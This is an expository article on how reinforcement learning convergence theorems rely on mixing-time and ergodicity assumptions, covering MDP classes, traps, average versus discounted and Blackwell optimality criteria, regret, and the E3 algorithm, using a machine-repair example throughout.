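# Mixing-time and uniform ergodicity assumptions in reinforcement learning convergence theory

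## Markov decision processes, long-run reward and irreversible outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Convergence theorems show that a particular learning algorithm comes close to the best reward available, usually with a bound on the number of steps it needs. Many of these theorems assume that the effects of past states and actions fade quickly, whatever the agent does. Researchers state this assumption as a bound on a mixing time, as uniform ergodicity, or as a minorization condition (after some number of steps, the possible futures from all starting points share a common part). Proofs about policy-gradient methods often rely on a bounded distribution-mismatch coefficient, which limits how much the agent's experience can underrepresent the states that matter.

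Assuming that the effect of every action fades implies that the effect of every mistake fades too. This matters for environments in which an agent can cause permanent damage. Stating the consequences exactly requires some terms from Markov chain theory.

### The model, and a machine that can break

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that affects later transitions or rewards.

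A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A deterministic policy picks one action per state. A positive policy gives every action in every state a probability above zero, as the softmax policies of deep reinforcement learning do. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain with transition matrix

$$P^\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

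This induced chain is what an onlooker would see who could watch the states but not the choices.

A small repair example illustrates most of what follows. A machine is either working or broken, and while it is working, its operator can run it carefully or fast.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | careful | 0.8 | working |
| working | fast | 1 | broken with probability $p = 0.1$, otherwise working |
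| broken | any | 0 | working with probability $r$, otherwise broken |

The repair probability $r$ is the only number left open. There are two deterministic policies worth telling apart, "always careful" and "always fast".

### Where a chain ends up

A state is recurrent under a policy if the chain, started there, returns to it with probability 1. Otherwise the state is transient, and the chain eventually leaves it for good. Recurrent states are grouped into recurrent classes. The chain can get from any state in a class to any other, and it never leaves the class. Suppose $r > 0$ in the repair example. Under "always fast" the two states form one recurrent class, since the machine keeps breaking and being repaired. Under "always careful" the working state is a recurrent class by itself and the broken state is transient.

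A stationary distribution is a distribution $\mu$ over states that one step of the chain leaves unchanged, $\mu P^\pi = \mu$. If the chain has a single recurrent class, there is exactly one such distribution, and $\mu(s)$ is the long-run fraction of time the chain spends in $s$. A chain with two recurrent classes has one stationary distribution on each class, and every mixture of the two is also stationary. The starting state or random transitions determine which class a run ends up in, and therefore which of the two distributions describes its long-run behavior.

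Total variation distance measures how far the chain still is from $\mu$. For two distributions it is the largest disagreement about the probability of any event:

$$\|\mu-\nu\|_{TV} = \max_{B}|\mu(B)-\nu(B)| = \tfrac12\sum_s|\mu(s)-\nu(s)|.$$

The mixing time is the number of steps after which this distance is at most 1/4 from the worst starting state:

$$t_{\text{mix}} = \min\Big\{t : \max_s \big\|(P^\pi)^t(s,\cdot)-\mu\big\|_{TV}\le \tfrac14\Big\}.$$

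Intuitively, the mixing time is how long it takes until the current state carries little information about the starting one. The threshold of 1/4 is a convention, and any constant below 1/2 would do. After $\ell$ mixing times the distance is at most $2^{-\ell}$, so after ten it is below 0.001.

The mixing time is infinite if the chain has a second recurrent class, because the long-run distribution then depends on the starting state. It is also infinite if the chain is periodic. For example, a chain that strictly alternates between two states spends half its time in each, but its distribution at step $t$ never settles, because the starting state and whether $t$ is odd or even determine the current state. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes aperiodicity as necessary but hardly restrictive in practice, since a single action with some chance of leaving the state unchanged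 typically makes the chain aperiodic. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, use a weaker measure, the $\varepsilon$-return mixing time, which tracks the average reward instead of the state distribution.

Each policy in an MDP induces a Markov chain with its own mixing time. Assuming a bound on the mixing times of all policies is much stronger than assuming one for the optimal policy alone.

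### Gain, bias and span

The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step:

$$J^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The long-run average reward may depend on the starting state $s$. If the chain has one recurrent class, it does not, because every run eventually enters that class and the reward collected before then has no effect on the long-run average.

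The gains in the repair example take two lines. Let $r$ be above zero. A careful operator eventually has a working machine and keeps it, so the gain of "always careful" is 0.8. Under "always fast", breakdowns and repairs must balance in the long run, which means $\mu(\text{working})\,p = \mu(\text{broken})\,r$. The two probabilities sum to 1, so $\mu(\text{working}) = r/(p+r)$. The machine earns 1 while it works and nothing otherwise, and the gain is therefore

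$$J^{\text{fast}} = \frac{r}{p+r}.$$

Careful running is better when $r/(p+r) < 0.8$, that is, when $r < 4p = 0.4$. With a repair probability of 0.5, fast running earns about 0.83 per step, slightly more than the 0.8 from careful running. With a repair probability of 0.1 it earns 0.5, and with 0.01 only about 0.09. Randomizing between the two actions cannot earn more than the better of the two, because an MDP of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy.

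Two starting states can have the same gain and still differ in total reward, because one of them offers a better start. The bias records this head start or deficit. For an aperiodic chain it is

$$V^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-J^\pi(s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

and the expected total reward over a long horizon $T$ is then roughly $T\,J^\pi(s)+V^\pi(s)$. (For a periodic chain the partial sums oscillate, and the definition averages them.) If starting in one state costs three units of reward, once, compared with starting in another, the biases differ by three. When the gain $J^\pi$ is the same everywhere, the two quantities satisfy

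$$J^\pi + V^\pi(s) = r^\pi(s) + \sum_{s'}P^\pi(s,s')\,V^\pi(s'),$$

where $r^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in $s$ under the policy. In words, reward now plus the expected head start tomorrow equals the average reward plus the head start today.

The span of the bias is its largest value minus its smallest. It measures how much more one starting state can be worth than another when both lead to the same gain, and hence how much reward the agent can lose through a mistake from which it recovers. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, call the bias "differential value", and Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, call it "relative value".

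### Classes of MDP

How much the starting state can matter depends on which states lead to which, and theorists sort MDPs accordingly. The usual classes, as Sayedana and colleagues and Lee and Ryu give them, are these:

- Recurrent: under every deterministic policy, all states together form one recurrent class.
- Unichain: under every deterministic policy there is one recurrent class, plus possibly some transient states.
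- Communicating: for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability.
- Weakly communicating: there is a closed set of states that communicate in this sense, and every other state is transient under every policy.
- Multichain: no restriction, so a policy may have several recurrent classes.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, point out that the difference lies in the quantifiers. The recurrent and unichain conditions constrain every policy, including absurd ones, while the communicating conditions ask only that some suitable policy exist. They give the strict inclusions

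$$\text{recurrent}\subset\text{unichain}\subset\text{weakly communicating},$$
$$\text{recurrent}\subset\text{communicating}\subset\text{weakly communicating}.$$

Some MDPs are both unichain and communicating, but neither condition implies the other. In an MDP with two rooms and the actions "stay" and "move" in each, the agent can always get from one room to the other, so the MDP is communicating. It is not unichain, because the policy "always stay" has two recurrent classes, one per room. If instead the agent ends up in the second room whatever it does in the first, and can never go back, the MDP is unichain but not communicating.

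The two-room example also shows why Arora and colleagues call the unichain condition too stringent. An MDP with deterministic transitions is unichain exactly when any two cycles in its transition graph share a state, so having two states where the agent can stay in place violates the condition. Connecting two unichain environments with a path in each direction also generally produces an MDP that is weakly communicating but not unichain.

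A policy that plays every action with positive probability in every state provides a simple test for the weaker conditions. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that the MDP is communicating if and only if the resulting chain has one recurrent class and no transient states. In a weakly communicating MDP, the chain may have transient states, but they must be transient under every policy.

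In a unichain MDP, each policy's gain is the same from every starting state, whereas a weakly communicating MDP guarantees this only for the optimal gain. In the two-room example, the gain of an agent that always stays put depends on the reward in its first room. An optimal policy moves to the better room, so starting in the worse room lowers its bias but not its gain.

"Multichain" has a second meaning in the literature. Under the wide definition above, every weakly communicating MDP is multichain. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) uses the word for any MDP that is not unichain, which includes the two rooms but not the one-way door.

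### Several meanings of "ergodic"

The word "ergodic" is more confusing, because authors define it differently and the theorems use it in their assumptions. The repair example with $r > 0$ satisfies some of these definitions but not others.

Kearns and Singh call a policy ergodic if its chain has a well-defined stationary distribution, and they call an MDP unichain if every policy is ergodic. Every policy in the repair example is ergodic in this sense. Lee and Ryu call an MDP ergodic if the chain of every policy is irreducible (every state can reach every other) and aperiodic. The repair example does not meet this definition because a careful operator never breaks the machine and so never visits the broken state. It also does not meet the definition of Sayedana and colleagues, who use "ergodic" to mean recurrent and do not mention aperiodicity.

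Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, require every policy's chain to be aperiodic and have a single recurrent class. Read literally, this permits transient states, so the repair example again satisfies the condition. But the literal reading conflicts with their remark that every ergodic MDP is communicating, since the one-way door has a single aperiodic recurrent class and is not communicating. They may therefore have meant the stricter condition. Lee and Ryu (2025) use the same wording in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, so a reader has to check the definition in each paper, even when the authors overlap.

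Other papers assume only that a suitable policy exists. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines ergodicity as the ability to eventually reach any state from any other under a suitable policy, which is equivalent to the communicating condition. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* requires a single policy that visits every state infinitely often, and describes this as the least demanding version of the assumption.

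### Traps

None of these definitions allows for a mistake that lowers the gain forever. A trap is a set of states that no action can leave and in which the best reachable gain is lower than outside it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a closely related definition based on regret, the expected reward that a learner forgoes compared with an optimal policy. Learning, in this sense, means that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, and a trap is a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to $T$. This definition is slightly wider because it also includes a state from which the agent may still escape but will, with some fixed probability, fall into a closed set of worse states whatever it does.

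Kosoy's example shows why traps are a problem for every algorithm. In the first state, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while action $b$ leads to a second state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment is identical except that $a$ and $b$ are swapped. Before its first action, an algorithm has no information about which environment it is in, so it picks $a$ with the same probability $q$ in both. Its expected regret is then at least about $(1-q)T$ in the first environment and $qT$ in the second, and one of these is at least $T/2$. Collecting more data cannot prevent this, because the algorithm can only tell the environments apart by taking an action that may lead to the trap.

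*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable, and it adds a recoverability assumption. An agent that switches to the optimal policy at any time must be able to regain most of the value, with a shortfall that shrinks over time. According to Kosoy, most regret bounds avoid the problem either by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes and then resetting the environment after each one or no longer counting the damage from earlier ones. Neither approach fits an agent that has to learn to run an expensive machine while using it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* states that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

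A trap is a change that the agent cannot reverse and that lowers the gain it can attain. Suppose that a repaired machine has a visible weld but runs as well as a new one. The model then has three states: working without a weld, working with a weld, and broken. The first breakdown changes the state permanently, since no action removes a weld, but it does not lower the attainable gain, because the welded machine can earn as much in the long run as the unwelded one. If the weld cut output by a tenth, and $r$ were below 0.4, the same transitions would contain a trap. A permanent loss of gain requires a permanent change of state, because a policy that was certain to return to the earlier state would also restore the old gain.

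Kosoy's formal definition of a trap-avoiding action reflects this distinction. It takes the best value achievable after each action, with reward $n$ steps ahead discounted by $\gamma^n$ and the total rescaled by $1-\gamma$, and lets $\gamma$ approach 1. The limit is the best long-run average reward achievable after that action. The trap-avoiding actions are those that maximize this limit, regardless of how many states they close off.

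The classes of MDP depend only on transitions, whereas a trap also depends on rewards. A weakly communicating MDP has no trap under any reward function, because its optimal gain is the same from every state. An MDP that is not weakly communicating has either two separate closed sets, which no action can leave, or one closed set and, outside it, states among which some policy can remain forever. If the reward is 0 inside one of these closed sets and 1 everywhere else, that set is a trap. Weak communication is therefore exactly the condition that excludes traps for every reward function, but it also excludes the harmless weld. Every meaning of "ergodic MDP" above implies weak communication, so an MDP that is ergodic in any of these senses contains no trap.

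If $r = 0$ in the original two-state example, no action leads out of the broken state, so it is a trap with gain 0. "Always careful" then has two recurrent classes, with a gain of 0.8 per step from working and 0 from broken. "Always fast" has gain 0 from both states, because the machine eventually breaks with probability 1. For any $r > 0$, even one in a billion, the MDP is weakly communicating again and both states have the same optimal gain, which is 0.8 for $r$ up to 0.4 and $r/(p+r)$ above that.

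## What the long-run average reward leaves out

If the repair probability is one in a billion, a broken machine takes a billion steps on average to work again. A careful operator who starts with a broken machine forgoes 0.8 units of reward in each of those steps, or 800 million on average. The long-run average reward is still 0.8 per step from either starting state.

### Finite losses and permanent ones

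Two policies have the same gain if their expected total rewards never differ by more than some amount $L$, however long they run. The gain is the limit of the average reward over $T$ steps, and the two averages differ by at most $L/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. A larger $L$ only means the difference may take longer to shrink.

Suppose that $r = 0.0008$, so that a repair takes 1,250 steps on average, and that we add a state in which the machine is new and not yet installed. Proper installation leads to the working state and hasty installation to the broken one. Either takes one step and earns nothing. Two policies differ only in this choice, and both run the machine carefully whenever it works. Both end up in the same recurrent class, the working state, but the hasty policy first loses an expected $0.8 \times 1{,}250 = 1{,}000$ units. Its average reward is lower by about 0.1 after 10,000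 steps, by 0.001 after a million and by a millionth after a billion, and the difference is zero in the limit. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore list as a problem that the average-reward criterion cannot distinguish a policy that earns a lot early on from one that does not.

A permanent change that doesn't affect later rewards, like the harmless weld, has no effect on the gain either. An owner who objects to the weld has to penalize it in the reward function. A one-time penalty when the weld first appears, even of a million units, doesn't change the gain, whereas a penalty of 0.001 on every step from then on lowers it by 0.001.

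A permanent drop in reward does change the gain. If the weld cuts output by a tenth, careful running earns 0.72 per step instead of 0.8, and the shortfall reaches 80,000 units after a million steps and keeps growing. Any permanent difference in reward per step eventually adds up to more than any finite loss, so the average criterion ranks policies by their long-run reward per step alone. A policy that earns 0.001 more per step ranks higher even if it first loses a billion units and needs a trillion steps to catch up.

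Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the disagreement between criteria with an environment in which the first action commits the agent to one of three paths. The first path has the highest total reward over five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second is best, at 59.0 against 58.5 for the third. The third is best under the average criterion because it eventually yields a reward of 11 per step, and it would still be best if the initial stretch without reward were a thousand times longer.

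### "Youthful mistakes"

Kearns and Singh remark that a learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes", meaning low reward early in learning, when success is measured by average reward but not when it is measured by discounted reward. Discounting multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the first $T$ steps carry a fraction $1-\gamma^T$ of the total weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry 63 percent, and a learner that earns nothing in them can collect at most 37 percent of the maximum discounted reward. In average reward, the weight of those 100 steps approaches zero as the run gets longer.

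In the installation example, the hasty policy loses a fraction

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma r}$$

of the discounted value that the proper one collects. This is 93 percent for $\gamma = 0.99$, 11 percent for $\gamma = 0.9999$ and about 0.12 percent for $\gamma = 0.999999$. An algorithm that guarantees a policy within 1 percent of the best discounted value could therefore return the hasty policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

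"Recover" here refers only to the average reward, since the 1,000 lost units do not come back. Even recovering the average requires the best gain to remain achievable, which it does because Kearns and Singh are assuming a unichain MDP at this point.

For the discounted case they set a weaker goal. After a number of steps polynomial in the horizon time $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the other parameters of the problem, the algorithm must have a policy whose discounted return from its current state is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from that state. This goal does not count anything the learner lost along the way, including permanent damage. With $r = 0$, a learner that has broken the machine meets the goal because no policy can earn anything from there.

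### Bias optimality and total reward

Theorists have several criteria that do count transient losses, and most of them come from looking at discounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, introduced this approach, treating the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one. The discounted value of a policy splits into

$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{J^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma} + V^\pi(s) + e_\gamma(s),$$

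where $J^\pi$ is the gain, $V^\pi$ is the bias and the remainder $e_\gamma$ vanishes as $\gamma \to 1$. The gain term dominates near 1, and the bias decides between policies whose gains are equal.

A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest gain from every state and, among the policies that do, the highest bias from every state. This definition distinguishes the two installation policies, whose biases in the uninstalled state are $-0.8$ and $-1{,}000.8$. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) calls an equivalent criterion without discounting average-overtaking optimality. This criterion takes the difference between two policies' total rewards at every horizon and averages these differences over horizons. Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, proved that there is always a stationary policy,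 one that does not change over time, that is optimal under a criterion of this type.

Bias optimality can also favor the less cautious policy. At $r = 0.4$ in the original repair example, "always careful" and "always fast" both have gain 0.8, but the bias of "always fast" is higher by 0.4 from both states because its operator collects the extra reward at once and loses reward to breakdowns later. In *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies*, Mahadevan (1996) tested the criterion on a queue whose controller decides which customers to admit, and found that a bias-optimal method used the queue much more efficiently than a gain-optimal one.

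Undiscounted total reward is simpler, but it is usually infinite. It works for tasks that end, which theorists model with a final state where the reward is 0 forever. Every policy that is sure to finish such a task has gain 0, so the average criterion cannot rank these policies. For example, if the owner decides to scrap the machine and can sell it for 2 units or for 1, both sales have gain 0, but the first has a higher total reward. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* notes that total-reward optimality coincides with bias optimality in models of this kind.

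### Veinott's hierarchy and Blackwell optimality

Now let the buyer offer either 2 units immediately or 1 unit now and 1 at the next step. The totals are equal, and so are the biases, but for any $\gamma < 1$ the immediate payment is worth $1-\gamma$ more. Arthur Veinott's criteria of 1969 detect such differences by magnifying them. A policy $\pi^*$ is $n$-discount optimal, for $n = -1, 0, 1, \dots$, if for every policy $\pi$ and state $s$

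$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\,(1-\gamma)^{-n}\big(V_\gamma^{\pi^*}(s)-V_\gamma^{\pi}(s)\big)\ge 0.$$

The criterion is gain optimality at $n=-1$ and bias optimality at $n=0$, and each level implies all the lower ones. The two sales tie at $n=0$ because the difference in their values, $1-\gamma$, tends to zero as $\gamma \to 1$. At $n=1$ the difference is multiplied by $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$, which gives 1, so the sales no longer tie. Payments of 2, 0 and 2 units on three successive steps differ in value from payments of 1, 2 and 1 by $(1-\gamma)^2$, and the lowest level that separates them is $n=2$.

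A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Equivalently, it is $n$-discount optimal for every $n$, so Blackwell optimality separates all of these pairs. Such a policy exists in every finite MDP. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this criterion to train language models to reason briefly. Among policies with the highest chance of a correct answer, the criterion selects the one with the shortest responses.

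How close to 1 is sufficient depends on the environment, and in the repair example a short calculation gives the answer. One fast step earns an extra 0.2 and breaks the machine with probability 0.1, which costs a discounted $0.8\gamma/(1-\gamma+\gamma r)$. For $r < 0.4$, careful running is therefore better exactly when

$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1.4-r}.$$

The threshold discount factor is about 0.714 at $r = 0$, 0.715 at $r = 0.0008$, and 0.99 at $r = 0.39$. When $r = 0$ and the discount factor is below the threshold, the optimal policy runs the machine fast even though this is certain to destroy it permanently. Discounting counts early losses, but it can also make a permanent loss worth accepting for a small immediate reward.

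In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) show that above this threshold, which they call the Blackwell discount factor, every discounted-optimal policy is also gain-optimal and Blackwell-optimal. Their result does not require ergodicity or communication between states. But the threshold can be extremely close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study two-player games that include MDPs as the one-player case. They report that with $|S|$ states, $1/(1-\gamma)$ may have to be of order $2^{|S|/3}$, which is about a million for 60 states. The running time of many algorithms for discounted problems grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

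These calculations assume a known environment. In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) describe the gain as "often too asymptotic" and ask whether a learner can use noisy data to find policies that meet the finer criteria. They construct an algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero at every level of the hierarchy. The learner has a harder time knowing when to stop collecting data. Suppose $r$ is exactly 0.4, so that the fast policy is bias-optimal. No finite amount of data can rule out a slightly lower $r$, for which the careful policy would have the higher gain.

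Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can stop in finite time with a guarantee of any chosen confidence if and only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality conditions. These require that in every state, no action leads to a higher expected gain than the policy's action, and no action tied on gain has a higher sum of immediate reward and expected bias. At $r=0.4$ both policies satisfy the conditions, so no learner can offer this guarantee. The theorem also assumes a communicating MDP, because learners "should not be punished for ending up trapped in low-reward states". The finer criteria therefore count the reward lost to a recoverable mistake, but the guarantee for learning them does not cover MDPs with traps.

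### Regret

All the criteria so far evaluate a fixed policy, not the process of learning it, so an algorithm can break the machine many times and still converge to a bias-optimal policy. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that trying to reach optimal behavior as fast as possible may incur unnecessarily large penalties during learning. They consider regret a more appropriate measure because it "penalizes mistakes wherever they occur during the run". A learner that installs the machine hastily and then behaves optimally has an expected regret of 1,000, which later good behavior does not reduce.

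The usual theorems, however, only bound how fast regret grows. Growth slower than $T$ guarantees only that the learner's average reward approaches the optimal gain. A specific rate such as $\sqrt T$ is more informative, but it still allows the total loss to grow without limit.

Suppose an operator with $r = 0.0008$ runs carefully except on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it tries running fast if the machine is working. Each try loses an expected 99.8 units, because there is a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000, less the extra 0.2. After a trillion steps, the operator has made about a million tries, broken the machine about 100,000 times and lost about 100 million units. The average loss is only 0.0001 per step and is still falling. The machine keeps breaking down even though regret grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt T$.

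### Where the average is the right measure

The average criterion is easy to defend for tasks that continue indefinitely and keep returning to the same situations. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives elevators, climate control, inventory management and queues as examples. The paper notes that discounting makes sense where early reward earns interest but is unsuitable in general. If an elevator controller will run for years, there is little reason to weight its first hour more heavily than later ones.

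The defense is strongest in a recurrent MDP, where every policy keeps returning to every state. An avoidable loss in any state then keeps recurring, which lowers the gain. The repair example is not recurrent, because a careful operator never returns to the broken state. Suppose the operator of a broken machine could choose between repair probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0008. Careful running has gain 0.8 with either, so a gain-optimal policy may use the slower repair, which loses an extra 992 units of reward.

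*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* goes further and concludes that in a recurrent MDP every gain-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. This is correct when only one policy is gain-optimal, but it can fail when several are. Suppose $r = 0.4$ and careful running earns 0.82 and breaks the machine with probability 0.01. Every policy now keeps visiting both states, and careful and fast running both have gain 0.8. The bias of fast running is higher by about 0.35 from either state, so careful running is gain-optimal but not Blackwell-optimal. The exception is minor in practice, since careful running earns only about a third of a unit less in total over the long run.

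For tasks that end, the same paper recommends replacing the final state with one that restarts the task, so that early losses recur in every episode. If each episode lasted 10,000 steps and began with a hasty installation, the loss of 1,000 units would recur in each one and lower the gain by about 0.1. The conversion requires that every policy be certain to reach the end of an episode and that the restart undo the damage, which may not be possible for an operator with only one machine.

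## The mixing time in the E3 algorithm

When Kearns and Singh first presented the Explicit Explore or Exploit (E3) algorithm in 1998, the convergence theorems for general MDPs were asymptotic. Q-learning, for example, approaches the optimal values if the learner visits every state infinitely often, but the theorem doesn't bound the number of steps the learner needs to do well. E3 learns from a single run, without resetting the environment, which Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, calls the most challenging setting for reinforcement learning. Kearns and Singh proved a bound on the number of steps E3 needs that grows polynomially with the number of states and with a mixing time $T$.

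### Why the bound needs a time scale

Kearns and Singh's argument for including $T$ uses a process with two states and only one action. State 0 pays nothing and leads to state 1 with probability $\Delta$ per step. State 1 pays $R$ forever. There is nothing to learn here, and the gain is $R$ from both states. But a run that starts in state 0 takes $1/\Delta$ steps on average to reach the paying state, and its expected average reward over the first $T$ steps is

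$$R\left(1-\frac{1-(1-\Delta)^T}{\Delta T}\right).$$

For small $\Delta$ this is about $0.37R$ after $1/\Delta$ steps, $0.9R$ after $10/\Delta$ steps and $0.99R$ after $100/\Delta$ steps. No algorithm can do better, so a bound that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the accuracy cannot hold for every $\Delta$.

A broken machine with a careful operator is the same process, with $\Delta = r$ and $R = 0.8$.

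The time scale also affects which policy is best. One policy may need a very long time to reach a remote state with a high reward, while another earns less in the long run but more over the next thousand steps. Kearns and Singh call such policies "simply incomparable". They ask the learner to compete with each policy only after a number of steps comparable to that policy's mixing time. In the discounted case, the discount factor sets the time scale. Rewards more than $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ steps ahead add at most $\varepsilon$ to the value of any policy in any MDP, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward.

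### The epsilon-return mixing time

Let $U^\pi(s,T)$ be the expected average reward of policy $\pi$ over the first $T$ steps from state $s$, and suppose that its gain $J^\pi$ is the same from every state. The $\varepsilon$-return mixing time of $\pi$ is the smallest $T$ such that

$$|U^\pi(s,T')-J^\pi|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } T'\ge T \text{ and every state } s.$$

Summing the equation for gain and bias over $T$ steps gives an expected total reward of $T J^\pi + V^\pi(s) - \mathbb E[V^\pi(s_T)]$. The expected average reward over $T$ steps therefore differs from the gain by at most the span of the bias divided by $T$, so the $\varepsilon$-return mixing time is at most about the span divided by $\varepsilon$.

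For "always careful" in the repair example, the calculation is exact enough to use directly. A run that starts with a working machine earns 0.8 at every step, so its average equals the gain from the beginning. A run that starts with a broken machine loses 0.8 per step for $1/r$ steps on average, or $0.8/r$ in total. Once $T$ is much larger than $1/r$, the average falls short of the gain by $0.8/(rT)$, which drops to $\varepsilon$ at

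$$T\approx\frac{0.8}{r\,\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this is 800 steps if $r = 0.1$, and 100,000 steps if $r = 0.0008$. Kearns and Singh give the mixing time of their two-state process as "on the order of $1/\Delta$", which is right for a fixed $\varepsilon$ but leaves out the factor $R/\varepsilon$. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) point out this factor in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. They note that it is easy to construct MDPs whose $\varepsilon$-return mixing time is about $D/\varepsilon$, where the diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps the best policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states that are hardest to connect. In the repair example with $r = 0.0008$, the diameter is 1,250.

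Kearns and Singh describe their measure as weaker than the standard mixing time because it only requires the reward to settle, not the distribution over states. For example, a policy may quickly enter a group of states that all give the same reward but take very long to spread out within the group, so its return mixes much faster than its state distribution. In the extreme case of a periodic chain that alternates between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0, the standard mixing time is infinite, but the average reward after $T$ steps is within $1/(2T)$ of one half. *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* (2022) similarly compares the standard mixing time with the diameter. In a cycle of $D$ states, the standard mixing time is infinite, and a small modification that makes the cycle aperiodic leaves the mixing time finite but arbitrarily long,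 while the diameter stays below $2D$.

Their Lemma 1 relates the two measures in the other direction. If, from $T$ steps onward, the probability of being in each of the $N$ states is within $\varepsilon/(NR_{\max})$ of its stationary value, then the $\varepsilon$-return mixing time is at most $3TR_{\max}/\varepsilon$. For careful running with $r = 0.0008$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the state distribution reaches this accuracy after about 6,600 steps. The lemma then gives a bound of about two million steps, while the true value is 100,000.

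Although the E3 definition is weaker, it can give a larger mixing time. With the usual threshold of 1/4, the standard mixing time of the same policy is only about 1,730 steps. By then the machine has probably been running for some time, and the standard measure does not count the reward the operator lost earlier. The average does include that loss, and making its effect on the average small takes far longer than repairing the machine.

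### The benchmark

The class $\Pi^{T,\varepsilon}$ contains all policies whose $\varepsilon$-return mixing time is at most $T$. E3 competes with the best gain in this class,

$$\mathrm{opt}(\Pi^{T,\varepsilon})=\max_{\pi\in\Pi^{T,\varepsilon}}J^\pi.$$

The benchmark never decreases as $T$ grows, because a longer time scale admits more policies. It equals the optimal gain once $T$ reaches the mixing time of an optimal policy.

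The benchmark can rise abruptly with $T$. In the repair example with $r = 0.0008$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, "always fast" mixes within 985 steps and has a gain of about 0.008, while "always careful" takes 100,000 steps to mix. For any $T$ in between, the benchmark is about 0.008, so the guaranteed value, the benchmark minus $\varepsilon$, is negative. At $T = 100{,}000$ the benchmark jumps to 0.8.

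This condition is much milder than a bound on the mixing times of all policies, because E3 needs a short mixing time only for the policy it is supposed to match. Other policies may mix slowly, and in the unichain version of the theorem, Kearns and Singh assume only that each has a well-defined stationary distribution. By contrast, *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) uses one mixing time that holds for every policy and assumes that every policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic.

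### E3 step by step

The algorithm receives the accuracy $\varepsilon$, an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the number of states $N$, the mixing time $T$ and the benchmark return. Kearns and Singh later remove the need for the last two inputs. They avoid needing $T$ by running the algorithm for $T = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. For each state, E3 records the average reward and how often each action led to each next state.

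1. Balanced wandering: in a state that it does not yet know, the learner takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. Known states: a state becomes known when the learner has tried every action in it $m_{\text{known}}$ times, which is enough for reliable estimates.
3. Known-state model: the learner builds a model with the known states and one additional state, $s_0$, which stands for everything else. Every transition that would leave the known states leads to $s_0$, and the model has no way out of $s_0$.
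4. Exploitation plan: on reaching a known state, the learner computes offline the plan with the highest reward over the next $T$ steps in this model. In this computation $s_0$ pays nothing. If the plan's average reward is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the benchmark, the learner follows it for $T$ steps.
5. Exploration plan: otherwise the learner follows a different $T$-step plan, which it computes in a copy of the model where $s_0$ pays $R_{\max}$ and every known state pays nothing. As soon as it enters an unknown state, during either plan, it returns to balanced wandering.

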